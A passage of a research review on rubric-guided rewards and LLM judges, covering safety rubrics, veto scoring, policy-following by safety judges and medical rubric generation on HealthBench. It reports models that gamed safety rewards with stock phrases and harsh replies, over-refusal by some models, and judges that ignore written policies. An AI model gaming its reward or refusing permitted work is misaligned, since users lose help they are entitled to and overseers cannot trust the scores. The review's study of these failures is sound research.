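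Training that rewards only safety can make this worse. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to satisfy safety criteria with stock phrases and overly harsh replies. One remedy it lists is to score safety and helpfulness separately, then train for helpfulness within a safety constraint.

Two recent training methods use a different reward for harmless prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a reward model's helpfulness score with GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the answer is a refusal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before every answer. On a harmless prompt, it rewards the model only if the model concludes that the request is acceptable and then answers it. Both methods require harmless prompts to be identified in advance, and someone has to do that according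 to a policy.

### Why a weighted sum is the wrong rule

Even a rubric with the right prohibition can favour a harmful answer. Suppose that a man's former partner has blocked him and moved away. He asks a chatbot to write her a letter and to explain how to find her new address. Answer A does both and suggests counselling. Answer B declines to help him contact her, explains why, and suggests counselling. An invented rubric might score them like this:

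| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a sincere letter | 4 | Yes | No |
| Suggests support for coping with the separation | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Is clear and courteous | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to find her address | −3 | Yes | No |

The positive weights sum to 10, so answer A scores (10 − 3)/10 = 0.70 and answer B scores 6/10 = 0.60. The dangerous answer, A, scores higher even though the judge detected the danger.

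Raising the penalty to −5 puts answer B ahead, 0.60 to 0.50. But if the generator adds criteria worth 3 points for the letter's tone and length, answer A scores (13 − 5)/13 = 0.62 and answer B falls to 6/13 = 0.46. A penalty that works in a short rubric can fail in a longer one, and generators tend to write long rubrics. The penalty is sure to cancel all the points an answer earns only if it is at least as large as the sum of the positive weights.

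A veto rule does this directly. If $s^{+}(y)$ is the score of answer $y$ on the positive criteria alone, then

$$s_{\text{veto}}(y) = s^{+}(y)\prod_{j \in V}\bigl(1 - h_j(y)\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the set of prohibitions, and $h_j(y)$ is 1 if the answer violates prohibition $j$ and 0 if not. A single violation multiplies the score by zero. Answer A gets 0 and answer B gets 0.60. Extra criteria about the letter would still lower answer B's score, but they couldn't put answer A ahead. ProRubric's grouping is a weaker version of this penalty because an answer that fails one group can still earn credit from the others.

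A veto also lets one mistaken verdict reduce a good answer's score to zero. If the judge wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each prohibition, independently, then with five prohibitions it will reject about 10% of safe answers, and with 20 it will reject about 33%. A veto therefore needs a short list of precisely worded prohibitions, and each should state what it doesn't cover. A veto can also slow training, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if every sampled answer breaks a rule and scores 0.

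### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

One early remedy was for people to write the policy as rules that a model could check. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes OpenAI's version, and App Developer Magazine's *OpenAI model safety improved with rule-based rewards* summarises the three kinds of response it distinguishes. A hard refusal, for example to a request for advice on committing a violent crime, is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for subjects such as self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state. For a harmless request, the model should comply.

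The rules are short statements about an answer, called propositions, and how each one is rated depends on the kind of response wanted. Saying "I can't help with that" is required in a hard refusal and desired in a soft one. Threatening or insulting language is unacceptable in both. Mentioning the safety policy is undesired in all three kinds of response. A rubric can therefore distinguish a good refusal from a bad one, which a check for refusal alone can't do.

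*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* says that human annotators without precise instructions can produce data that make a model overcautious or judgemental. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* adds that existing feedback can become outdated when a policy changes, whereas developers can edit a rule. OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, alongside its usual training on human feedback.

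These rules are the same for every response of a given kind. They can check that a refusal is polite, but they don't specify which details would make a particular answer dangerous. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also starts from a written standard, taking many of its criteria from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. It grades answers on a scale for each criterion and gives the criteria adjustable weights. Developers can then see and change the trade-offs, but an answer's merits can still offset a violation unless the violated criterion has a large enough weight.

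### DiagSafe: from policy to prompt

*Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagSafe, a benchmark in which a model is given the relevant policy before it writes a safety rubric for each prompt. The researchers collected 204 provisions from public safety guidelines in places including the EU, the United States and China. A language model merged them into 84 categories of harm and drafted a specification for each, which safety experts revised. Each specification defines the category, states the principles behind it, and lists forbidden and permitted behaviour.

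For each prompt, a model called Hy3 writes a rubric based on the specification for the prompt's category. On average, a rubric has 4.5 safety items, each describing one harm that an answer to the prompt might do, together with exemptions such as neutral discussion of a concept. An answer counts as unsafe if it triggers any of these items and no exemption applies. Eight fixed items produce a separate usefulness score from 0 to 3, on which a bare refusal gets 1.

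One prompt asks the model to play a warm, funny man answering questions about the gas in cream canisters, including how it feels to inhale it and how to make it. A rubric based only on the request would reward warmth and completeness. Under the DiagSafe rubric, an answer that gave production steps and one that described the pleasure without enough warning were both unsafe. An answer that described the sensation but stressed the nerve damage passed, as did two refusals. One refusal also offered a dessert recipe, which can raise its usefulness score but doesn't change its safety verdict.

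To test the method, the researchers compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 236 answers. Each judge worked from a generic safety prompt, from the category specification, or from the prompt's own rubric:

| Judge | Generic safety prompt | Category specification | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.29% | 86.86% | 95.34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.51% | 82.63% | 89.41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.17% | 84.75% | 90.25% |

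Giving the judge the specification made little difference, but turning it into a rubric for the prompt raised agreement by 5 to 9 points. Pairs of judges also agreed more with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.83 to 0.86 when using the rubrics, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 when using the generic prompt. Hy3 may have an advantage as a judge because it wrote the rubrics, but the other two judges also gained.

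This is good evidence that a model can write useful safety criteria when it has a policy to work from. It doesn't show that such rubrics are as good as human ones, because Li and colleagues had no human-written rubrics to compare them with. Experts found 251 of 252 sampled rubrics reasonable and usable, but it is easier to approve a list of criteria than to notice which ones are missing.

The test also leaves out two difficulties of ordinary use. The rubric writer already has each prompt's category of harm, because the researchers generated the prompts from those categories. Nearly all the prompts are also harmful (reviewers accepted 324 of 336), so the benchmark can't measure how often a model refuses an innocent question. *RePolicy* (2026) addresses the first difficulty for AI agents by training a safety judge to choose the applicable policy from a library that includes irrelevant ones,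 before reading it in full and giving a verdict.

Scoring usefulness separately still shows some overcaution. GPT-OSS-120B gave few unsafe answers but mostly scored below 1.5 for usefulness across the main categories of harm, while Qwen3.6-27B scored above 2.0 with an unsafe rate mostly below 15%. Unhelpful models aren't always safe. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 1.43 for usefulness and was unsafe 41% of the time.

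### Do judges follow the policy?

A policy helps only if the judge applies it instead of the standard it learned in training. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges altered definitions of safety. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, but following the new definitions would have required changing over 15%. The judges were also just as accurate under the ordinary definition when the researchers left it out of the prompt, which suggests that they had hardly been using it.

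The word "unsafe" seems to make the judges apply a standard from training instead of the written one. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" but kept the same definitions, the judges responded more than twice as strongly to the changes, so they hadn't simply misunderstood. In most of these tests the judges classified users' requests, not models' answers, but a smaller test on answers had similar results.

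Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that judges responded much more to policy changes. They tested four inexpensive models on records of AI agents at work. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The two results are compatible because the studies made different changes. Weng and colleagues changed how much risk the policy tolerated, and their sample had an unusually large share of borderline cases. Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as unsafe, sometimes in ways that contradicted the models' training.

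But the agent judges also reacted to changes that should have made no difference. When a policy was reworded without changing its meaning, for instance by moving the exceptions to the front, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the variation between identical runs. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no change beyond that variation. The smaller judges could give noticeably different safety scores under two rubrics that express the same policy in different words.

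These findings may explain why DiagSafe's rubrics worked better than its specifications. A judge with a specification still has to decide whether an answer is unsafe, and may rely on what it learned in training. With a criterion such as "gives steps for producing the gas", the judge can check for something visible in the answer. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by asking the judge which criteria an answer meets without telling it that the task concerns safety.

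### Agents and lenient rubrics

An AI agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable, for example by deleting the wrong files. The training method in *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the whole record of a task on four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, what it told the user, and whether it helped. GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task. Programs check nearly all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool, and only the refusal check needs a model.

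The weights depend on the kind of request:

| Request | Tool use | Inputs | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Legitimate but sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

This addresses both kinds of error, since helping with a harmful task earns nothing and refusing a harmless one loses most of the reward. Some criteria are strict, and breaking one gives the whole dimension a penalty score, but this is only a partial veto. Dimension scores normally run from −1 to 1. If the penalty is −1, an agent that breaks a strict tool rule on a sensitive task but does everything else perfectly still gets (−2.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 2.5)/8.5 = 0.41.

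Loye and colleagues trained three models on 2,353 synthetic tasks, 2,000 of them harmful. Training with RUBAS, their detailed rubric reward, lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. Simple rules about refusing and calling tools lowered it to 24.2%, and a reward from a safety classifier lowered it to 26.0%. The model's score on a test of ordinary tool use fell modestly, from 83.7% to 79.5%. For Qwen3-14B, RUBAS beat simple rules by only 1.6 points (24.8% against 26.4%), so most of the evidence that the detailed rubric helps comes from the smaller model. On the third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training collapsed with both simpler rewards, while RUBAS reduced risk from 37.1% to 28.2%.

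The researchers also had people revise the rubrics for 200 tasks and compared the scores. The human-revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because people tightened criteria that were too permissive or too vague. GPT-5.1's scores differed from the human-revised ones by 0.115 on average, slightly less than the 0.120 difference between its own repeated attempts. Loye and colleagues take this as support for using its rubrics.

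However, the average difference doesn't show the direction of the errors. Random variation between attempts partly cancels out over many tasks, but consistent leniency doesn't, and in training it rewards behaviour that a human reviewer would have penalised. People revising an existing rubric may also miss things they would have included if writing their own, so the true gap could be larger. Training one copy of the model on the original rubrics and another on the revised ones would show how much the leniency matters.

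## Why is medical judgement hard to put into a rubric?

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion, so their rubrics are an uncertain standard for testing generated ones. Generated rubrics still fall well short of that standard. In one test on HealthBench, the best ones covered only half of what the physicians had asked for.

### How often do physicians agree?

To check its model grader, OpenAI had physicians read an answer and a single criterion, then mark the criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each a combination of a question, an answer and a criterion. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

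Agreement on 77.5% of cases is less impressive than it sounds. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The kappa, or agreement beyond chance, is therefore

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

Little of the disagreement between physicians comes from a few unusually strict or lenient graders. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate those two because no physician graded the same case twice. Chance could matter a lot. In a breast biopsy study they cite, pathologists who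 saw the same borderline slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

These verdicts cover only the 34 general criteria that several physicians had validated, not the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for individual conversations. A criterion that specifies a dose may be easier to apply than one about whether a referral is clear. The verdicts also don't measure how similar two physicians' rubrics for the same question would be, which is the human baseline needed to interpret a generated rubric's recall.

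### What does it mean to match the physicians?

Borgohain and Mariathas report that OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Its macro F1 was 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for finding the criteria an answer meets and for finding those it doesn't.

The choice of measure is important here, since a judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts without reading anything. The other rows in this table are estimates calculated from the rates above, treating every case as having two graders:

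| Judge | Verdicts matched | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 77% | 0.44 |
| Another physician | 78% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.709 |
| Right on every case where the physicians agree | 89% | 0.80 to 0.86 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as another physician would have. No verdict can match both physicians when they disagree, so there is a ceiling on the score. Borgohain and Mariathas think GPT-4.1's score mostly reflects this ceiling, but the ceiling seems to be higher than 0.709. If the estimate of the ceiling is roughly right, GPT-4.1 also made mistakes on cases where the physicians agreed.

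Matching a typical physician is also a weaker guarantee for a model than for a person. When many physicians each grade a few answers, their quirks partly cancel out, but a single model's quirks affect every answer it grades and can systematically favour one kind of answer.

Another oddity of the standard is that physicians' own answers score poorly on physicians' rubrics. *RubricRAG* reports an average score of 0.366 for physician-written answers to 300 HealthBench questions, although the judge was a small model. This fits Skalnes and colleagues' finding that expert rubrics gave physicians' answers higher scores than deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time, with ties counted as failures.

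Medical judgement is probably hard to put into a rubric because writing a rubric is a different task from replying to a patient. Physicians leave out most of what they could say in a reply, but a rubric lists everything that might deserve credit. An answer with a high HealthBench score therefore covers what physicians would list, but it may not be the answer they would give. This is consistent with the training runs in which a model's coverage rose while its referrals became harder to find.

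HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark, covers clinicians' own tasks: consultations about care, documentation and medical research. According to *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly*, a blog post by the vendor iatroX, OpenAI reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in its ChatGPT for Clinicians product, higher than the score of physicians who had unlimited time and full web access. The model may have given better answers, or the criteria may give points for material that physicians don't think is worth writing down. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often physicians agree on the new criteria, and which answers physicians prefer when they don't know who wrote them.

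### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

*RubricRAG* tests whether a model writes better medical rubrics after reading physicians' rubrics for similar questions. For each new question, a search program finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set, and Qwen3-14B reads their rubrics before writing its own. The researchers compared this with giving the model 20 random examples, training it to imitate physicians' rubrics, and training it with rewards based partly on similarity to the physicians' criteria.

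| Method | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Score correlation | Average score of physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 random examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Imitation | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| Similar questions' rubrics | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |

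(The correlation here runs across questions, with one physician-written answer to each. The last row is for the version that wrote its rubric without reasoning first, which did better than the version that reasoned.)

Retrieving similar rubrics worked best on every measure of agreement. The results for the trained models show that a generator can learn physicians' wording without learning what physicians check. Imitation increased the overlap in wording, but the criteria were less similar in meaning than the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning produced the same word overlap as imitation, but its scores followed the physicians' scores less closely than any other method's.

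The −0.035 in the first row is strange because it means physicians' answers scored below zero on average. One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. In it, a user in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric written from the question alone has five criteria that add a total of 17 points and five that subtract a total of 17. But the criteria that subtract points describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, so an ideal answer would meet all ten and score (17 − 17)/17 = 0.

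The rubric written with retrieved examples makes this mistake in only one of its five penalties, and an ideal answer would score (57 − 10)/57, or about 0.82. The model therefore seems to learn how to use minus signs partly from the examples. Random examples alone raised the average to 0.397, so the gain over random examples, from 0.466 to 0.545 in correlation, is the fairest estimate of what retrieval adds. Retrieval also requires rubrics that physicians have already written for similar questions, and a new field won't have them.

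### Looking up the medicine

A generator can also consult medical sources. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Llama 3.3-70B in several roles. It turns the user's question into web searches restricted to authoritative medical sites, combines the results, and splits them into separate facts. Another step identifies what the user needs from the reply, including patient details missing from the message. The model then drafts a rubric and checks it against these facts and needs, adding what is missing and deleting what has no support.

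Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 254 English HealthBench conversations. A judge checked whether the generated rubric as a whole implied each of the physicians' requirements, so several narrow criteria could together cover a broad requirement.

| Rubric | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.2% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, from the question alone | 6.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o, from the question alone | 40.8% | 28.0% |
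| Full system | 50.2% | 29.2% |

The full system missed half of the physicians' requirements, and about 70% of its criteria matched nothing in their rubrics. As with RubricBench, an unmatched criterion may still be sensible. The gain over GPT-4o was smaller on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark, where the full system's recall was 31.9% and GPT-4o's was 28.8%.

When Chen and colleagues removed the step that splits the evidence into medical facts, recall on HealthBench fell by only 0.4 points, though the system still had the evidence itself. Removing the step that works out what the user needs lowered recall by 14.6 points. On the Chinese benchmark, the losses were 5.2 and 23.9 points respectively. These models seem to lack knowledge of what matters to a particular user more than they lack medical knowledge.

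A separate test measured whether the rubrics help a judge notice a single clinical error. GPT-4.1 took a good answer and made one change, for instance deleting a warning sign or adding unjustified reassurance. It then served as the judge, scoring both versions:

| Rubric | Good answer scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% |
| Generic | 27.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 68.6% |
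| Full system | 38.2% | 61.8% |

The system's rubrics doubled the detection rate, and the judge never scored the damaged answer higher, but it still tied the two answers in 62% of pairs. In a clinical setting, a tie between an answer with the right warning and one without it is a failure. The paper also reports an AUROC (a measure of how well scores separate good answers from bad ones) of 0.977, which is hard to reconcile with so many ties. The test didn't include the physicians' own rubrics, so it can't show whether those rubrics would have caught more errors.

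Chen and colleagues also used the generated rubrics to improve answers. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered the 254 questions. A larger model then compared each answer with a rubric and listed the edits needed, and the small model made those edits. The average score, graded on the physicians' rubrics, rose from 59.0% to 68.2%. Criticism without a rubric raised it to 64.4%, which is 3.8 points lower. Editing with the physicians' rubrics raised it to 74.1%, but those edits were based on the same criteria used for grading.

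This gain looks better than the interventional transfer results on HealthBench, where editing a strong model's answers to pass a generated rubric made them meet at most 11% of the expert criteria they had missed. The choice of starting model may explain much of the difference, since a small model's answers probably lack obvious points that any sensible rubric contains.

### Reducing the physicians' criteria to 29

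A short shared list might replace thousands of separate criteria if physicians keep making the same demands in different words. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) at Optum AI tried this in *Health-SCORE*. They grouped HealthBench criteria with similar meanings, cleaned up the groups by hand, and wrote 29 criteria to represent them. One criterion, which forbids inventing clinical information that the user didn't report, replaces separate checks for made-up patient details and laboratory results.

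A model then selects the criteria relevant to each prompt, about 11 or 12 on average, which is close to the number in a physician's rubric. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with all 29 criteria, it scored 0.051 on the physicians' rubrics for HealthBench's health data tasks, compared with 0.345 when they used only the relevant ones. GPT-5, which received the criteria in its instructions rather than through training, scored 0.486 with all of them and 0.597 with the selection.

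As a training reward, the shared criteria did about as well on these tasks as the physicians' rubrics for individual prompts, and better than rubrics GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt. This suggests that much of what the physicians' criteria reward is general care with the task, such as following the requested format or asking for missing information.

But Yang and colleagues built the list only from the health data theme. Its tasks involve turning records and test results into notes or summaries, so the prompt often contains many of the facts the judge needs. In the swollen calf question, by contrast, nothing in the user's message indicates that massage could be dangerous. Under a shared criterion against unsafe advice, the judge would have to supply that fact itself. The 29 criteria also carry equal weight, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so a fabricated test result lowers the score no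 more than a formatting error does.

### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

A study in Rwanda gives less reason than the HealthBench results to think that a good model can stand in for a physician as a judge. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians and five LLM judges rate about 3,000 responses that models and clinicians had written to questions from community health workers. The raters scored each response from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of the local context.

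A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. The length column shows how much the odds of a higher score rose when a response was longer by one standard deviation, where 1 means no effect:

| Rater | Equivalent criteria, out of 11 | Overall tendency | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to the clinicians | 2.57 |
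| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 1 or 2 (the paper gives both) | Harsh | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Very lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 |

Combining several judges into a weighted jury raised the best result only from four criteria to five. The judges other than GPT-5 penalized irrelevant material too little. The judges handled missing information better.

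The clinicians weren't a reliable standard either, since the average kappa between two of them was 0.32. The judges agreed much more with one another (0.53) than with the clinicians (0.22), as one would expect if they share assumptions that the clinicians don't. The clinicians were also biased toward responses written by other clinicians, which they scored noticeably higher. Applying the 0.2-point rule to each clinician would show how many of them pass.

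The judges failed most clearly on potential demographic bias. They gave nearly every response a perfect score on this criterion, but the clinicians found possible bias in some of them. The clinicians' ratings don't establish how many responses were biased, but judges that almost never report bias aren't useful for detecting it.

Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench uses specific yes/no criteria, while theirs were general and scored on a five-point scale. Judges also struggled with graded scales in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. The setting and the language differed too, so we can't tell from the study which factor caused the poor agreement. Most of the judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English, though GPT-OSS improved. The researchers used simple prompts without Rwandan clinical guidelines, which they think might have narrowed the gap. All five judges date from 2025.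 Rerunning the judges on the same responses with specific yes/no criteria would help separate the effect of the rubric from that of the setting.

Model judges can do much better on a narrower medical task. In the preprint *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, human evaluators and models graded summaries of clinical records with an established nine-item rubric. The best model, o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human evaluators, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge of summaries can look up most of what it needs in the record. But having something to compare with isn't always enough. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues asked models whether answers to French medical questions meant the same as a reference answer, and the verdicts depended on where the answer being judged came from.

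### Missing facts about the patient

Physicians disagree most when the question leaves something out. HealthBench's developers had physicians label many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty involved, separately from the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas compared these labels with the disagreements:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information wouldn't resolve | 13.4% |
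| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference to how often physicians disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that an answer should admit it. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Of the seven themes, the one about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate, at 30.0%.

Suppose a parent writes only that a baby has a fever, and the answer explains how to keep the baby comfortable and says to see a doctor if the fever lasts three days. The criterion is "appropriately recommends urgent care", which *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives as an example of wording that leaves the decision to the judge. A physician who pictures a one-year-old may mark the criterion as met, while one who pictures a newborn will mark it as not met, because a fever in a newborn can be an emergency.

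A better criterion would be "Says that a baby under three months old with a fever needs medical care the same day". Both physicians could check this without guessing the baby's age. But whoever writes it has to know that age changes the advice. This may be why Chen and colleagues' system relied so heavily on the step that works out what the user needs and lists the missing facts.

Clearer questions and criteria would solve only part of the problem. The uncertainty labels explained just 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and evaluative wording, criterion length and answer length together explained 1.2%. Most of the 34 criteria were evaluative, so the estimate for wording can't show how much disagreement would change if physicians graded criteria as specific as the one about a baby under three months.

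### What only an expert would include

The question from the rural health post shows what generated rubrics leave out. Both of Qwen's rubrics sensibly require an urgent transfer and a list of danger signs. The physicians' rubric also covers what to do before the transfer. If the umbilical cord comes out first, the answer should advise raising the hips and not pushing the cord back. For heavy bleeding after the birth, it should mention massaging the uterus. The physicians' rubric also deducts 10 points for recommending manoeuvres that a person in labour could not perform on herself.

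Neither generated rubric mentions the cord or those impossible manoeuvres. The rubric written from the question alone even treats managing complications without professional care as something to avoid, which is a reasonable default in a city but less useful where help may be hours away. Writing the physicians' criteria requires imagining the setting as well as the condition. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* describes health systems in which workers with narrow training provide much of the care, equipment and treatments may be scarce, and people often don't speak English. Advice that is correct in a large hospital can be impossible to follow there.

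The physicians' rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The physicians may have meant two different techniques, but a judge could easily apply both criteria to the same sentence. A generator that omitted either criterion would lose recall, even though a reviewer might well delete or rewrite them. This is a reason to have a second physician check an expert rubric before using it to grade generated ones.

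### Rare harms and averages

An average over a benchmark can also hide the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health* that RAND lists among its external publications, identifies 332 conversations about mental health among HealthBench's 5,000. The mix is uneven. The numbers of conversations below are calculated from the published percentages:

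| Subject | Share of mental health conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

In a sample of 500 scored conversations, the mental health scores differed from the overall scores by only −0.034 to +0.047, so there is no sign of a large hidden gap for mental health as a whole. But the benchmark has too few conversations about the most dangerous situations to reveal a gap there. If a model's score on all three psychosis conversations dropped from 1 to 0, its average over the full benchmark would fall by only 0.0006.

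Reporting each subject separately, as the paper recommends, would reveal such a failure but wouldn't make the estimate reliable. Suppose a model gave no dangerous answers in the 15 conversations about suicidal crisis. Its true rate of dangerous answers in similar conversations could still be as high as about 18%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. To show that the rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 such conversations with no dangerous answers.

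It also matters who sets the standard. *Mindbench.ai*, which describes a platform for evaluating models in mental healthcare, criticizes HealthBench because clinicians from other fields graded most of its mental health cases. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) addresses part of this with a clinician-reviewed subset of the mental health conversations. But a subset can't add conversations about psychosis. Someone with experience of these emergencies would have to write new ones, along with criteria for the specific mistakes that could be fatal.

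## How is a judge tested in domains it was not built for?

A judge or rubric generator that works well on everyday requests can fail in a specialised field. In one comparison, OpenRubrics' generator predicted general preferences almost as well as the best method, but its rankings of answers on finance, law and health barely agreed with the experts' rankings. Researchers test for this in several ways, which differ in what they withhold from the system during training.

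### What the test holds back

| Held back | Example | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts in a known domain | Train on some HealthBench questions, test on others | The system hasn't just memorised its training questions | Whether it works outside that domain |
| A whole domain | Train on chat and mathematics, test on safety | Some of what it learned carries over | Whether it carries over to any other domain |
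| A new kind of rubric | Train on three score levels, test on four | The judge doesn't depend on a familiar layout | Whether it knows the subject |
| A new language | Train on English, test on Portuguese | The judge can apply criteria in that language | Whether it knows local standards |
| A new judge for the same rubric | Write with one model, apply with another | The rubric doesn't depend on one judge's habits | Whether the criteria are right |

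GenRubric's medical result comes from the first design. Chen and colleagues trained its generator to imitate rubrics from RubricHub, which includes medical questions, so HealthBench tested it on new prompts in a domain it had already seen. That can still be a hard test, because questions in one domain may have little in common. Tkachenko and colleagues showed their generator expert rubrics for other tasks from the same dataset, and the rubrics it wrote didn't improve. They suspect that the tasks differ too much for one task's rubric to be a useful model for another's.

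For a whole domain, the cleanest test is to train the system twice, once with the domain $d$ in the training data and once without it, and compare its accuracy $A$ on that domain:

$$G_d = A_{\text{with } d}(d) - A_{\text{without } d}(d)$$

Suppose a judge trained without any safety examples scores 62% on safety. That could mean that its training doesn't carry over to safety, or just that the safety questions are hard. If the judge scores 80% when it is retrained with safety examples in place of some of the others, leaving them out lowered its score by 18 points. If it scores 63%, the questions are hard. This comparison takes an extra training run for each domain. Testing a finished model on available benchmarks avoids those runs, but the results are harder to interpret.

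### Safety and the OpenRubrics judge

OpenRubrics' training data covers instruction following, reasoning and general helpfulness. Liu and colleagues used it to train Rubric-RM, which consists of a rubric generator and a judge, both built on Qwen3-8B. They tested Rubric-RM on two categories of RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. Those categories were focus and precise instruction following, and Yue and colleagues later tested it on three more.

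| RewardBench 2 category | In OpenRubrics' own tests | Qwen3-8B, no rubric | Rubric-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Yes | 74.4% | 85.0% |
| Precise instruction following | Yes | 30.0% | 43.9% |
| Mathematics | No | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| Factuality | No | 52.2% | 43.9% |
| Safety | No | 69.6% | 37.2% |

Rubric-RM beat the model it was built from by more than 10 points in both of the original categories. It gained little in mathematics and did worse in the other two, losing 32 points on safety. Difficulty alone can't explain the safety loss, since the model it was built from got most of those questions right.

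When the untrained Qwen3-8B judged with Rubric-RM's rubrics, it scored 42.4% on safety, so the rubrics account for about 27 of the 32 points lost and the trained judge for the other 5. This fits the RubricBench finding that generated rubrics tend to reward compliance with the request.

Rubric-ARM, which also learned from OpenRubrics data, scored 42.7% on safety. Its judge scored 94.7% when Yue and colleagues replaced the rubrics with Eval-Skill's safety instructions. The judge could evidently handle safety questions given suitable guidance. But Eval-Skill had learned those instructions from 100 labelled safety cases in the same benchmark, so safety was no longer a new domain for this combination.

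In the same tests, two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, a judge trained to reason before giving its verdict, scored 44.4% and 31.5% on safety. Without scores for the models that RM-R1 started from, we can't tell how its training affected its performance on safety.

### Is medicine new to a model trained on science?

Liu and colleagues also tested Rubric-RM on HealthBench, using a version trained on the science-related part of OpenRubrics. It scored 68.3, compared with 51.8 for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote and applied its own rubrics. They credit the gain to training on rubrics from the right domain.

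That claim is about training in a domain, so the HealthBench test shouldn't be read as evidence of transfer to a new one. Liu and colleagues chose the science data to match the test. OpenRubrics has two sources that could count as science data: MegaScience, which covers physics, biology and chemistry, and Medical-o1, a collection of diagnostic reasoning problems. If the science part includes Medical-o1, medicine was already in the training data. HealthBench would still be new in other ways. Its prompts are conversations, and physicians set its standard, whereas reward models picked the better answers in OpenRubrics' medical data.

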